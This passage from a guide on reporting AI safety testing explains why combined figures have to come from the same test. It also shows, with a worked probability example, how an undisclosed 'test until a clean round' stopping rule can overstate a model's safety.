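The items also need to describe the same test. If the hours come from a bounty on an older model and the result comes from a short trial of the new one, a sentence that combines them will mislead readers even though both numbers are correct.

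The stopping rule is the easiest item to leave out of a report, and it can change the meaning of all the others. Suppose a developer fixes the flaws found in each round of testing and tests again until a round finds none. If serious flaws always remain and each round has a 40% chance of missing them all, the developer has a 92% chance of getting a clean round within five tries. A report on that round alone could give every other item accurately and still make the model look much safer than it is.
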